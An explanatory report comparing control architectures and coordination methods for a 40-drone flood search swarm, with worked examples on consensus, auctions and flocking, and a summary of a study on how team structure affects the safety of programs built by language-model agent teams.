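The drones also have to agree that the controller has gone. Suppose drone 1 is the controller and flies behind a hill. Under the tail-number rule, the drones that lose its signal make drone 2 the controller, while the rest keep following drone 1. The swarm now has two controllers, which may send two drones down one street and none down the next. The altitude rule tends to pick a drone well placed for radio contact, but altitudes change constantly, so the designers would have to keep the role from passing back and forth between drones.

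A successor needs an up-to-date record of the search as well. After four minutes, 40 drones will have covered about 2.4 square kilometres, and a new controller without the record might send them over it all again. Copying the record to the possible successors every ten seconds would avoid most of this repeated searching. The operator also needs to know which drone to send the next order to.

### Comparing the four on five attributes

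Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare the architectures on five attributes:

- resilience, or how well the swarm keeps working as conditions get worse
- predictability, or how well the operator can tell in advance what the swarm will do with an order
- influence, or how far the operator can still change the swarm's behaviour
- speed, or how quickly the swarm processes an order and acts on it
- technological sophistication, which they associate with the ability to do complex tasks

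Ekelhof and Persi Paoli conclude that no architecture is best on all five. Centralised control is relatively predictable because the operator gives detailed orders and only one machine stands between the operator and the rest of the swarm. Relying on that machine also makes the swarm less resilient. An ensemble-level swarm receives only a goal and can reassign its own tasks when drones fail, which makes it resilient but harder to predict. They also expect it to start work sooner, since no controller has to translate the order into individual instructions. But the more a swarm can do without human input, the less influence the operator tends to have during the mission.

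Behavioural control partly avoids the conflict between sophistication and predictability because the operator knows which program is running, even when that program is elaborate. This holds as long as the library contains a program that suits the situation.

Their account of hierarchical control is harder to follow. They recommend it when a swarm is too large for one controller to reach every unit, but also report that it works particularly well in small groups, because passing orders down takes longer as the group grows. The delay depends on how the swarm grows. If each leader gets more followers, it has more messages to send. Another layer of leaders adds one more relay but multiplies the number of drones that an order can reach.

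The rankings are the judgement of Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, who devised the five attributes for their study and say that no group of swarm developers has endorsed them. They rank the architectures assuming the same swarm size and environment, and conditions that don't change during the mission. That last assumption fits badly with resilience, which they define as the ability to keep going when conditions deteriorate.

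Counting sophistication as a merit in itself is also odd, because a rescue service might see it as something extra to buy, test and repair. Dropping this criterion would not change the conclusion, though, because centralised control would still be weak on resilience, ensemble-level control on predictability and behavioural control on influence.

The most important attribute can depend on the operator's circumstances during a mission. If rescue helicopters are flying over the town, their pilots need to know where the drones will go, so predictability should probably come first. If the flood has knocked out most of the radio masts, resilience matters more.

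### The case for central control

Two accounts from 2026 favour central control more than Ekelhof and Persi Paoli did. In *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) consider missions in which failure could lead to deaths. They conclude that central control, with backup command nodes and a network with several communication paths, will "outperform alternatives across all metrics". One of their main reasons is that an operator can more easily understand and correct a single decision-maker than the combined behaviour of many units.

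Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich's own table does not support so strong a conclusion. They rate decentralised control high for fault tolerance and robust communication, and centralised control medium for both, even with the backups. These ratings summarise earlier comparisons qualitatively rather than report new measurements. They also suggest strengthening central control by delegating some decisions and letting units act autonomously within broad orders. A centralised swarm with those additions is hard to tell apart from the hybrid architecture that they rate separately.

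Gábor Vásárhelyi, a Hungarian swarm researcher, came to a similar view through practical experience. In *Drone swarms* (2026), he recounts that he and his colleagues believed decentralisation was the only future for swarms. They tested decentralised flight with 50 to 100 real quadcopters and up to 5,000 simulated ones, and founded a company in 2015. Large-scale demand never really arrived, and the company moved into drone shows, where a ground station controls every drone.

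Vásárhelyi now lists several practical advantages of central control. A planner that sees the whole swarm can optimise all the routes together, missions are repeatable, and authorities can certify the system more easily. The drones can be simpler and cheaper because they do not have to negotiate with one another. Many interacting drones can behave chaotically, so he found enlarging a decentralised swarm to be one of the hardest problems in practice, although it should be easy in theory.

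His judgement deserves weight because it goes against his original hopes, but it is still a judgement, and he runs a drone-show company. Shows are also an easy case for central control because people plan the flight paths in advance. His central controller is usually a ground station, which, unlike a drone, won't be lost in a flying accident, though the radio link to it can fail.

The two accounts even disagree about which architecture adapts better. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich rate centralised control high on adaptability and decentralised control low, while Vásárhelyi describes central control as slower to adapt to local changes. They seem to mean different kinds of adaptability. A central controller can redirect the whole swarm with one new plan if the operator decides that the riverside now matters most, but a drone that meets a power line should not have to wait for instructions.

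Vásárhelyi recommends a hybrid that keeps as much central control as possible and decentralises only where the benefit is clear, as in last-minute collision avoidance. For the flood search, that could mean a central controller with two or three backups ready to take over, and drones that can avoid obstacles and finish their strips without further instructions. This design would be a poor choice if buildings or hills blocked the radio across much of the town.

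### Simulations and experiments

Measurements could settle some of these disagreements, but the available ones compare different things. In *Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation*, Sadik, Ashfaq and colleagues (2025) compared centralised, hierarchical and "holonic" control in simulated disaster-response swarms. In the holonic arrangement, drones form teams and communicate only with close neighbours. The simulation added two drones in each round and removed those whose batteries ran out. The centralised swarm levelled off at 14 drones, the hierarchical one at 44 and the holonic one at 126.

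These results follow almost entirely from the rates of energy use that Sadik and colleagues assumed. Each drone started with 700 units of energy. In a swarm of N drones, each drone used 10 + 5N units per round under centralised control, 10 + 3√N under hierarchical control and 11 under holonic control. A drone that uses E units per round lasts 700/E rounds, so a swarm that gains two drones per round should stop growing at about 1,400/E drones. Solving for N gives about 16, 46 and 127, very close to the simulated figures.

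The comparison therefore depends on whether a drone's communication overhead rises in proportion to the size of a centralised swarm. Sadik and colleagues justify this assumption with a worst case in which each drone must wait for all the others to transmit. Better scheduling could make the overhead much lower. They also assume that holonic communication starts only at 42 drones, so the 40-drone flood search would be too small to use it.

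Sadik and colleagues mainly propose letting a language model help the operator switch architectures during a mission. For search and rescue, they recommend centralised control for a small swarm with good communications and holonic control for a large one with poor communications. That seems reasonable, but their energy model doesn't show that the language model would choose well in a real disaster.

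Experiments with human operators give clearer support for leaving the division of work to machines. Operators of simulated unmanned vehicles performed significantly better when they gave the group a list of tasks than when they assigned tasks to each vehicle. Their performance also declined less as the workload increased. However, the experiments compared task assignment by a person with task assignment by the vehicles, so they do not show whether a robot controller would do better or worse than a decentralised swarm.

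In *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues (2012) studied people who guided a decentralised planner. Human help did not significantly improve performance on tasks that needed precise, rapid calculation. The researchers still see a role for people because automated planners can be brittle when something unexpected happens. In the flood search, an operator is unlikely to divide the strips better than the software does, but may know that a school was serving as a shelter.

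Settings can matter a great deal even within one architecture. In the picture-forming simulation, when each drone could see only a small part of the picture, the decentralised controller succeeded in 61 per cent of runs with its reference settings and in at least 98 per cent with the best settings from five tuning runs. A buyer would therefore learn little about the architectures by comparing a carefully tuned decentralised swarm with an untuned centralised one, or the reverse. The buyer would do better to test complete systems, with a controller failing halfway through the search.

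### An experiment with teams of software agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled test of how structure affects a group, using software agents. It compared single agents built on language models with teams of agents that used the same model. In the basic team, which closely resembled centralised control, a manager split the task into eight parts and handed them out to eight coders, who had no direct links with one another.

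In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the experiment, the team's program had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. For the other models, the gap ranged from about 1 point to 36.

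Srinivasan and colleagues then tried changing the team. A group chat helped somewhat with two models but was unreliable overall. Reviews did not reliably close the gap either, whether the coders reviewed one another, each had its own reviewer or the manager reviewed everything. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system also did not reliably help.

Across the five models, naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points over the basic team. Having the manager write a safety specification and share it with all the coders before they started raised it by 15 points, and doing both raised it by 32. A single agent did 24 points better than the basic team.

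The remedies were weaker on a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. The lead alone improved the safety score by less than 2 points, the specification alone by 5 and the two together by about 8, compared with 12 for a single agent. Using both is therefore more likely to help than using either one, but a team may still do worse than a single agent.

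Much of the gap on the sepsis task seems to have come from agents attending only to their own parts. Teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, and when they found it was missing patients, they were less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on this task, but only 16 per cent for the recommender. Srinivasan and colleagues observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so they can't be sure how much of the gap the behaviours caused.

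A third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, allowed a direct comparison between a flat team of 11 agents and a hierarchical team of 12. With one model and instructions that put business first, the flat team scored 0.81 points below a single agent on a seven-point ethics scale, and the hierarchical team scored 0.95 below. But many single-agent runs had no score. When Srinivasan and colleagues kept only the scenarios with complete data, the gap was 0.68 for the flat team and 0.51 for the hierarchical team. Because the ranking reversed, these figures give no good reason to prefer either structure.

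The sepsis result suggests a useful check for robot swarms. Forty drones could each search their own strip correctly and still miss a street between two strips because of a positioning error. A central controller that receives every drone's report could compare the combined map with the town. Without a central controller, designers have to assign the comparison to one drone, to all of them or to software on the ground. Whatever makes the comparison also needs the authority to send a drone back, and a shared definition of when a street counts as searched.

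The mechanism carries over less well. A drone that follows fixed rules ignores a gap when it has no rule for finding or filling it, not because it considers the gap another drone's responsibility. Giving it a title like "safety lead" would achieve nothing without the matching software. Drones that run language models might behave more like the agents in the experiment, but Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models and did not include crashes or lost radio links. In the flood search, a drone assigned to check coverage would have the same 10 per cent chance of failing as any other, so it would need a successor too.

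## Choosing how the units coordinate

Even after each drone has a strip to search, the drones have to adjust to one another because conditions in the town soon stop matching the plan. In the flood search, a drone found a family after four minutes and left 800 metres of its strip unsearched. The table shows how the other drones might deal with that gap under five coordination methods. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli list only four because they treat auctions as a form of consensus. The table lists auctions separately because dividing up tasks comes with different guarantees from agreeing on a number.

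| Method | How the gap gets filled | What the drones have to exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Leader-follower | The squad leader picks a drone and sends it. | Reports to the leader and orders back |
| Consensus | The drones share information until all have the same picture, then apply the same rule for who goes. | Repeated messages between neighbours |
| Auction | Each drone bids its extra flying distance, and the lowest bid wins. | Bids, and news of the winning bid |
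| Utility function | Each drone scores everything it could do next and goes if the gap scores highest. | Enough to know what the others are doing |
| Emergent coordination | Drones drift towards ground that has no mark showing a recent search. | Marks on a map, or nothing if the drones can sense one another |

### Following a leader

In its simplest form, leader-follower coordination gives each follower a fixed place relative to the leader, such as 100 metres to its right. A common rule is for the follower to fly towards that place at a speed proportional to its distance from it. Suppose a follower flies at half a metre a second for every metre it is out of place. To keep up with a leader flying at 5 metres a second, it has to be 10 metres behind its place. Nine followers that all take their positions from the leader each lag by 10 metres, but if they fly in a chain, each following the drone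 in front, the lags add up and the last drone is 90 metres behind its place. Transmitting speed as well as position removes the lag, because a follower can then match the speed directly.

Messages only have to go from the leader to the followers, and anyone who knows the leader's route can predict roughly where every drone will be, as long as the followers can hear the leader and keep up. But the followers also copy the leader's mistakes. If the leader's satellite positioning is wrong by 60 metres, the whole squad will search the wrong ground.

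A leader can also act as a planner. In one arrangement that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe, the operator sets the goals and picks the locations of interest, and the leader works out a path for every other robot. This coordination method is hard to distinguish from a centralised architecture.

### Agreeing on a number

Sometimes the drones need a shared figure. Suppose four drones have estimated how fast the water is rising, and their estimates are 10, 20, 30 and 40 centimetres an hour. Under the standard consensus rule, each drone repeatedly moves its value towards those of its neighbours, meaning the drones it can hear:

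new value = own value + e × (sum of the differences between the neighbours' values and its own)

The fraction e sets how far a drone moves at each step. Suppose e is 0.25 and all four drones receive one another's values. The drone with 10 adds up its differences from the others, which are 10, 20 and 30, and moves by a quarter of the total, to 25. The other three also move to 25, so the drones agree on the average after one step.

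If the drones are instead arranged in a line, each receives values only from the drones beside it. The first drone's only neighbour has a value 10 higher, so the first moves to 12.5. The second has one neighbour 10 lower and another 10 higher, so it stays at 20. The third likewise stays at 30, and the fourth drops to 37.5. The disagreement takes about 30 steps to shrink to a hundredth of its original size.

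The speed depends on the network's algebraic connectivity, usually written λ₂. This is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix, a table with a row and a column for each drone. Each diagonal entry is a drone's number of neighbours, and every other entry is −1 if the two drones hear each other and 0 if they don't. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a pattern of values that it otherwise leaves unchanged. The smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian is always 0, and λ₂ is above 0 only if a message can get from any drone to any other, directly or through relays.

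Each step multiplies a pattern of disagreement by 1 − eλ, where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue, according to *Convergence Analysis for Regular Wireless Consensus Networks* (2014). In the line of four, λ₂ is 0.586, so the slowest pattern keeps 85.4 per cent of its size at each step. When all four drones hear one another, λ₂ is 4 and the disagreement disappears in one step. *An Overview of Recent Progress in the Study of Distributed Multi-agent Coordination* (2012) gives λ₂ as the worst-case speed of agreement for the continuous form of the rule. A higher λ₂ also suggests that the network can better survive losing links, according to *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026).

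One well-placed link can therefore make a large difference. If the first and last drones in the line of four can also hear each other, λ₂ rises to 2 and the hundredfold reduction takes seven steps. A line of 40 drones would need about 3,000 steps, which at ten exchanges a second is five minutes, most of the time the search should take. Linking the two ends would cut the number of steps to about 750.

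### When agreement fails

On a connected network where every link works in both directions, the drones converge on the exact average if e is small enough. But a value of e that works on one network can fail on another. If 40 drones all hear one another and e is still 0.25, each overshoots so far that every step multiplies the disagreement by nine. One standard choice, which *Distributed Optimization of Finite Condition Number for Laplacian Matrix in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) mentions, is 1 divided by the number of units. For these 40 drones that gives 0.025, and they would agree in a single step.

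Delays can have a similar effect. If the four drones that all hear one another calculate each correction from values one step old, the drone that started at 10 goes to 25, then 40, stays at 40 for a step, returns to 25 and then 10, and repeats this cycle forever. The drones in a line would still settle under the same delay, because they make smaller corrections. Lowering e to 0.1 would let the fully connected group settle too, in about ten steps. *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (Olfati-Saber and Murray) analyses delays and changing links separately. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) includes both in a general account of the method.

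A lost message can make the drones agree on the wrong average. If the drone with 10 misses the message from the drone with 40, it moves to 17.5 while the others reach 25. At the next step they all agree on about 23.1, and none of them can tell that the true average was 25. Fernando, Detweiler and Bradley (2020) warn in *Co-Regulated Information Consensus with Delays for Multi-Agent UAS* that small vehicles with little power to spare are prone to message delays and losses, which can break the performance guarantees.

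A broken sensor is worse. A drone that keeps transmitting 400 and never updates its own value in effect becomes an unintended leader, and it will eventually pull all the others up to 400.

Averaging also suits only some decisions. If half the drones plan to pass a church tower on the left and half on the right, the average takes them into the tower. The drones can vote on choices like this, but the full count has to reach every drone. If 21 drones vote to search the riverside next and 19 vote for the hospital, any drone that misses three of the riverside votes will count 18 to 19 and head for the hospital.

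To choose a leader, the drones can use another kind of consensus, in which each drone adopts the highest number it has received so far. A line of 40 drones would agree on the highest number within 39 steps, while agreeing on an average would take thousands.

### Sharing data over a poor radio link

If all the drones have the same information, each can apply the same rule and reach the same answer without negotiating. The difficulty is getting the information to all of them. *Consensus-based data sharing for large-scale aerial swarm coordination in lossy communications environments* (Davis, Chung and colleagues, 2016) presents two algorithms for this, tested in simulation and in live flights. In both, a drone keeps asking for the data it lacks. Under the "lazy" algorithm, only the drone that produced the data replies, while under the "eager" one, every drone that has a copy replies.

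Zhang, Zhang and colleagues later compared the two algorithms in simulations in *Transmitter-Selection aided Adaptive Consensus-Based Data Sharing for UAV Swarms*. When a quarter of messages were lost, the eager algorithm was slightly faster but sent much more data. When 75 or 90 per cent were lost, it was faster and sent less. Suppose five drones have a copy and three in four messages are lost. A single reply has a 25 per cent chance of getting through, while five independent replies have a 76 per cent chance that at least one will. Sending the extra copies then adds less traffic than it saves by avoiding further requests and repeats.

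Zhang and colleagues proposed a compromise in which only the best-placed drone replies. Each drone that has the requested data starts a timer, which is shorter for drones that receive the request more clearly. The drone whose timer runs out first sends a short signal that stops the others from replying. If two drones can't receive each other's signals, both may reply, but that only wastes a message, which is less trouble than losing a competing claim to the same task.

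### Bidding for tasks

In an auction, each drone calculates the value of a task and bids that amount, and the highest bid wins. Suppose two drones can each take one of two tasks, searching a school or a clinic. Drone A values the school at 10 and the clinic at 9, while drone B values them at 9 and 1. If the software accepts the highest bid first, A gets the school and B gets the clinic, for a total of 11. The best assignment sends A to the clinic and B to the school, for a total of 18. The auction doesn't find this assignment because A's bid for the school doesn't reflect the low value B places on the clinic.

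Drones can run such an auction without an auctioneer. In the consensus-based bundle algorithm, each drone builds an ordered list of tasks by repeatedly adding the task that most increases the list's value, as long as its bid beats the best bid it has received for that task. The drones then send the winning bids to their neighbours. A drone that has been outbid on a task drops it and every task it added later, because it valued those later tasks assuming it would also do the lost one, and then bids again.

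Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, proved that no two drones end up claiming the same task and that the total value is at least half of the best possible. In the example, the total of 11 is above the guaranteed minimum of 9, which is half of 18. The total can be as low as half. If A valued both tasks at 10 and B valued them at 10 and 0, an unlucky tie-break would produce 10 out of a possible 20.

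The proof assumes that messages can reach every drone, through relays if necessary. The half-value guarantee also assumes that the drones calculate their bids from the same accurate information. If their information differs, the algorithm can still remove conflicts, but the total value may be lower. On a fixed network with synchronised messages, the number of rounds is at most the number of tasks times the number of links between the two most distant drones. For 40 tasks, that means up to 40 rounds if all the drones can communicate directly and up to 1,560 if 40 drones form a line.

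The remaining condition is diminishing returns, meaning that a task never becomes more valuable to a drone because of other tasks already on its list. Bids based on distance can easily break this condition. A drone might have to fly 800 metres to visit a street on its own, but only another 50 metres if it has already accepted a job next door. The auction for a single gap in the flood search avoids the problem. If the drones bid the same way for lists of several gaps, the proof would no longer apply, though the results might still be good.

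### Auctions when messages go missing

Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, tested how well such methods work when messages are lost. In one simulation, four robots had to divide ten targets among themselves before moving. An allocation counted as stable if it assigned every target exactly once and stayed the same for at least ten further rounds of messages. An asynchronous version of the bundle algorithm, in which robots don't need to wait for one another, produced stable allocations in 98 of 100 trials when every message arrived, but in only 9 when half were lost.

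Two other methods were stable in all 100 trials even with half the messages lost. In one, each robot solves the whole assignment problem for itself. This method sent no allocation messages because the test gave every robot the same information about target and starting positions, so the result is little guide to how well it would work if the robots started with different information. In the other method, each robot predicts what its teammates will choose and uses their messages to resolve conflicts, so its stability despite lost messages is more impressive.

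The bundle auction looked much better in complete missions, where robots kept reallocating targets as they moved. Across 24 kinds of poor communication, its longest route averaged 26.9 steps on the grid, against 24.5 for the best method. Robots that never settle on a perfect plan can still visit every target, though they may visit some twice. A result about 10 per cent slower would probably be tolerable for the flood search. A delivery service that must not send two vehicles to the same address might care more about the failed allocations.

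Computing time also depended on how far ahead the robots planned. With 50 targets, the bundle auction took a median of 310 seconds of computing on a laptop to plan all the visits in advance, nearly as long as the flood search itself. In complete missions with 50 targets, it took only about a quarter of a second in total, because the robots planned at most two tasks ahead.

A second study, *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (Lott and Honary, 2026), varied how many future tasks a robot could claim. With perfect communication, raising the limit from one to 12 reduced the bundle auction's total travel by 19 per cent but made the longest route 46 per cent longer, because a few robots took most of the work. When a quarter of messages were lost, the best limit for total travel fell to two, and a limit of 12 led to 14 per cent more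 travel than a limit of two.

The longest route taken by any robot was shortest with a limit of one, whether or not messages were lost. The longest route is the better measure for a flood search, which isn't over until the last drone finishes, so the drones should probably bid for one gap at a time. These simulations used only four robots and no obstacles, so a designer would need to repeat the comparison with 40 drones and the radio conditions of a real town.

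### Scoring every option

A utility function turns a goal into a score. Each drone estimates the benefits and drawbacks of every action it could take next and chooses the one with the highest score. Suppose a find is worth 100 points. A distant street has a 30 per cent chance of a find and loses 10 points for the flight, so it scores 20. A nearby street has a 10 per cent chance and loses 1 point, so it scores 9. The drone goes to the distant street, and any other drone that makes the same calculation goes there too.

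To prevent this, designers can have each drone count only what it would add to the group's total. Once one drone has taken the distant street, a second would add no benefit there and would still lose 10 points for the flight, so it chooses the nearby street. The drones now need to know one another's plans. If that knowledge is accurate and they change plans one at a time, every change raises the group's total, so with a finite number of options they must eventually stop changing plans.

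They may stop at a poor plan, as in the two-task example. Suppose a task that both drones attempt counts once, at the higher value. With A at the school and B at the clinic, the total is 11. It drops to 9 if A moves to the clinic and to 10 if B moves to the school, so neither drone moves, although swapping places would raise the total to 18. Designers can let drones propose swaps, but checking pairs or larger groups of drones takes more messages and computing.

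Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that utility functions can be seen as a generalisation of consensus. The averaging rule fits this description because it reduces a penalty equal to the sum of the squared differences across all the links. In the line of four, the penalty falls from 300 to 212.5 at the first step. A utility function can add other aims to that penalty, such as covering an area, but then someone must decide how much weight to give each aim. The drones will follow those weights even to places where no rescuer would go.

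### Flocking and leaving marks

With emergent coordination, the drones need no plan for the group. Craig Reynolds, who worked in computer animation, published the best-known example in 1987. His simulated birds followed three rules, usually called separation (keeping a distance from neighbours), alignment (matching their speed and direction) and cohesion (moving towards their average position). Rahman and colleagues later gave the same rules to language models.

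At each moment, the bird combines the three and adjusts its course. A drone can do the same without radio messages if its cameras or other sensors can measure its neighbours' positions and movements, which makes the method attractive where radio fails. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that some experts compare it to a jazz ensemble, whose players coordinate by reacting to one another.

Alignment is a form of consensus on direction, so it has the same weakness when the group splits. If a tall building divides the flock and the two halves lose sight of each other, they can settle on different courses and never rejoin. The three rules also don't direct the drones to search. A flock could follow them across the town and miss most of it, and no drone could detect whether the search was finished. To cover an area, designers often drop alignment and cohesion and have the robots move away from obstacles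 and one another until they have spread out.

Proofs exist for some simple behaviours. Kolling and colleagues describe one for robots gathering at a single point. It covers several kinds of fixed and changing networks, but assumes that each robot knows where its neighbours are and that there are no obstacles. Later researchers needed only a sensor that detects whether another robot is in a narrow range ahead. A flooded town is full of obstacles, so neither result would guarantee that the drones could gather there. More complicated group behaviours are much harder to predict from the robots' rules.

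Units can also coordinate through signals left in the environment, as ants do with scent. In the flood search, each drone could mark the squares it has searched on a digital map and move to the neighbouring square with the weakest mark. The marks would fade so that drones eventually return to check the roofs for new arrivals. If a mark loses 1 per cent of its strength every second, it falls to half after 69 seconds and to about 2 per cent after 400. At that rate, drones might revisit streets well before finishing the first search, so the marks should probably fade more slowly.

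Unlike ants, drones usually have to keep their marks in software, so they still need radio to share them. If two groups lose contact, each has a map without the other's marks, and both may search the same streets. Physical beacons would avoid this, but someone has to carry, place and power them.

There is some evidence that simple local rules tolerate poor communication. Kolling and colleagues describe tests with 40 real robots, each running the same program and reacting to those nearby. The system was relatively robust to lost and late messages. However, the robots were gathering and spreading out, which is much simpler than searching for families and keeping a drone above each one found.

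### Rules that come from training

In all the methods so far, a person writes the rule. Designers can instead write a score for the group's performance and let a computer adjust each unit's controller over many trials. Kolling and colleagues describe an example in which researchers wanted small robots to gather. Each robot had three directional microphones, eight infrared sensors and a speaker, and a simple neural network connected every sensor directly to every output, including the motors. An evolutionary process adjusted the strengths of these connections, favouring controllers that brought the robots closer to the centre of the group.

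This process produced robots that gathered either in several stationary clusters or in a single cluster that moved about like a flock. A designer who wanted all the robots at one fixed point would have had to change the score or the training.

An engineer can easily read from such a controller how strongly the left microphone affects each wheel, but still has to run the robots together to learn whether they will form one cluster or several. In a larger network with several layers, the effect of one connection depends on many others, so an engineer learns much less from reading the connection strengths. Engineers can feed the network selected inputs and record its responses, but these tests cover only the situations they thought to try.

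Language models raise the same difficulty in a different form. In the flocking simulation that Rahman and colleagues published in 2025, anyone could read the prompts that stated the three rules, but no one could tell from them how the model turned those rules into a movement. The model also has far too many trained parameters for anyone to read them as a rule. Srinivasan and colleagues likewise had to study their agents' behavior to discover that the coders neglected the complete program.

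Training may still produce good coordination where people can't write a suitable rule, and engineers can restrict what the trained part does. For example, a learned model might estimate how long each drone will need to search a street, while an ordinary auction assigns the street. Engineers could then inspect the auction and check the estimates against actual times, though poor estimates would produce poor assignments. The half-value guarantee would hold only if the learned bids met its conditions, including diminishing returns.

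The Lott and Honary comparison of six allocation methods included no learned methods, so it provides no evidence on whether one would beat an auction when communication is poor. A fair test would give both the same sensors, radio links and computing time, and include towns unlike those used in training.

### Matching the method to the architecture

Some coordination methods suit certain control structures better than others. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli associate leader-follower coordination with centralised and hierarchical control, where some units already direct others. They suggest that consensus is perhaps most common with ensemble-level control, where no leader settles the details. Auctions suit this kind of control for the same reason. Emergent coordination also suits it, especially when conditions are uncertain and the drones can't exchange messages.

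Utility functions also suit ensemble-level control, because one broadcast can give every drone the same goal. A central planner could use the same function to compare complete plans, and might find the assignment worth 18. Under behavioural control, a stored program could use any of the five coordination methods. "Area search" might use an auction, while "hold formation" might have the drones follow a leader, so the operator would change the method by choosing a different program.

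Even so, designers can often change the architecture and keep the coordination method, or the other way round. For example, Guillet, Grand and Lesire describe a version of the bundle algorithm that lets one agent bid on behalf of another. The same auction can run with every robot bidding for itself, with a person bidding for all of them, or with a mixture. They report that in simulations it kept the original algorithm's solution quality and ability to reach agreement.

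One swarm can also use several methods at once. The flood search already combines squad leaders with an auction, and its designers could add a separation rule to keep neighbouring drones from colliding. That rule would have to take priority, because a drone that has won an auction should still get out of another's way.

The choices affect each other, because the architecture often determines which drones can hear each other by radio. Suppose the 40 drones form four squads of ten. Everyone in a squad can hear everyone else in it, but only the four leaders are linked across squads. With e at 0.1, reducing a disagreement a hundredfold would take about 160 steps, or 16 seconds at ten exchanges a second. Removing some of the links between leaders to save battery would slow agreement further, even with the same consensus rule. If all 40 drones could hear one another, a suitable e would bring them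 to agreement in one step.

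## Getting the intended group behaviour from individual rules

A designer who has chosen an architecture and a coordination method still has to write the program that every drone will run. The rescue service wants something from the group, such as a complete search of the town, but the program can only specify how one drone responds to what it senses and hears. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that swarms "may not be amenable to conventional design processes". Their source, Ilachinski (2017), wrote more strongly in *AI, Robots, and Swarms* that swarms are "not generally amenable" to such processes, because their behaviour arises in a complex adaptive system, one whose many parts keep adjusting to one another and to their surroundings. He added that there is no general method for getting from individual rules to a desired group behaviour. The passage is brief (it is on page 123, not page 223 as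 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli have it), and most of the argument for it is elsewhere in his report.

### Requirements that don't split

Engineers usually manage a large project by dividing it. In the V-model, which Ilachinski describes as the typical approach, they work down from the overall requirement to a specification for each part, then back up, assembling the parts and checking each stage. This works if parts that meet their own specifications add up to a whole that meets the requirement. Ilachinski points out that it also assumes the engineers know, when they write the specifications, everything they will later need to test.

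Some requirements of the flood search can be divided among the drones. To cover 4 square kilometres in 400 seconds, 40 drones can each search one strip, and a drone that finishes its strip in time has done its share whatever the others do. But the rescue service may also want drones to gather where most people need help, without abandoning the rest of the town. The number that go to the riverside depends on how the drones respond to one another, so there is no obvious share of this requirement to write into one drone's specification.

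Interactions also cause problems in ordinary machines. Ilachinski cites an example from sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. In 1979 an engine pylon broke away from a DC-10 airliner in Chicago. Slats on the left wing retracted, and the crew lost two warning systems. Investigators concluded that a qualified crew could have kept control after any one of these failures alone, but all three happened together at a critical point in the flight.

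Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and are tightly coupled, so that a failure spreads before anyone can isolate it. Ilachinski counts autonomous weapons among these systems. A search swarm may tolerate failures better because its designers can loosen the coupling, for example by having a drone hover for a few seconds when its neighbours' messages conflict.

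### Why the rules are a poor guide to the result

Feedback between units is probably the most important cause of unintended group behaviour. Imagine that one drone is already at the riverside and one at the hospital, and the other 38 choose in turn which place to help. If each drone chooses either place with equal probability, both places end up with between 14 and 26 drones about 97 per cent of the time. Now suppose the designer reasons that drones gather where people need them, and makes each drone choose a place with probability proportional to the number of drones already there. Every split from 1 and 39 to 39 and 1 is then equally likely, and the chance that both places get between 14 and 26 falls to one in three, because a few early choices change the odds for all the later ones.

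If each drone instead goes to whichever place has fewer drones, they always split 20 and 20. Reversing one preference in the individual rule changes the group's behaviour from erratic to regular. Ilachinski lists four ingredients of self-organisation: positive feedback, negative feedback, randomness and multiple interactions. A designer therefore can't remove feedback and still have a self-organising swarm.

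Designers often add randomness because identical drones with identical information would otherwise all make the same choice. Ilachinski describes robots from the 1990s that sorted scattered objects without communicating. They wandered at random, and the probability that a robot picked up or put down an object depended on how many similar objects it had met. Clusters formed although the rules did not specify them. The disadvantage of randomness is that two runs from the same starting point can end differently, so one successful demonstration is weak evidence that a swarm will behave as intended.

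A sensible rule can fail when a drone's decision takes time to have a visible effect. Suppose ten drones are needed at a riverside, and each drone in a swarm of 40 goes to the riverside if it counts fewer than ten drones there. If one drone decides every second and the flight takes 40 seconds, all 40 will have set out before the first arrives. A test with one drone would not reveal this problem. Counting departures instead of arrivals would fix it.

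Noise, or random error in a drone's measurements, can have effects far larger than the error itself. Forty drones might form a radio chain with 95 metres between neighbours and a radio range of 100 metres. If one drone misjudges its position by 10 metres, it may break a link and cut the chain in two, although the same error would hardly matter to a drone flying alone. Vásárhelyi's team encountered both noise and delay when it flew a decentralised flock of real drones in 2014. According to Ilachinski, the team had to allow for drift in satellite position readings and make the drones react faster so that they didn't overshoot or come too close to one another.

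The last cause is the number of possible combinations of behaviours. If each of the 40 drones can be doing one of five things (searching, hovering, flying to a gap, avoiding an obstacle or going home), the swarm has 5⁴⁰ joint states, or about 9 × 10²⁷. A computer that checked a billion states a second would take about 290 billion years to check them all.

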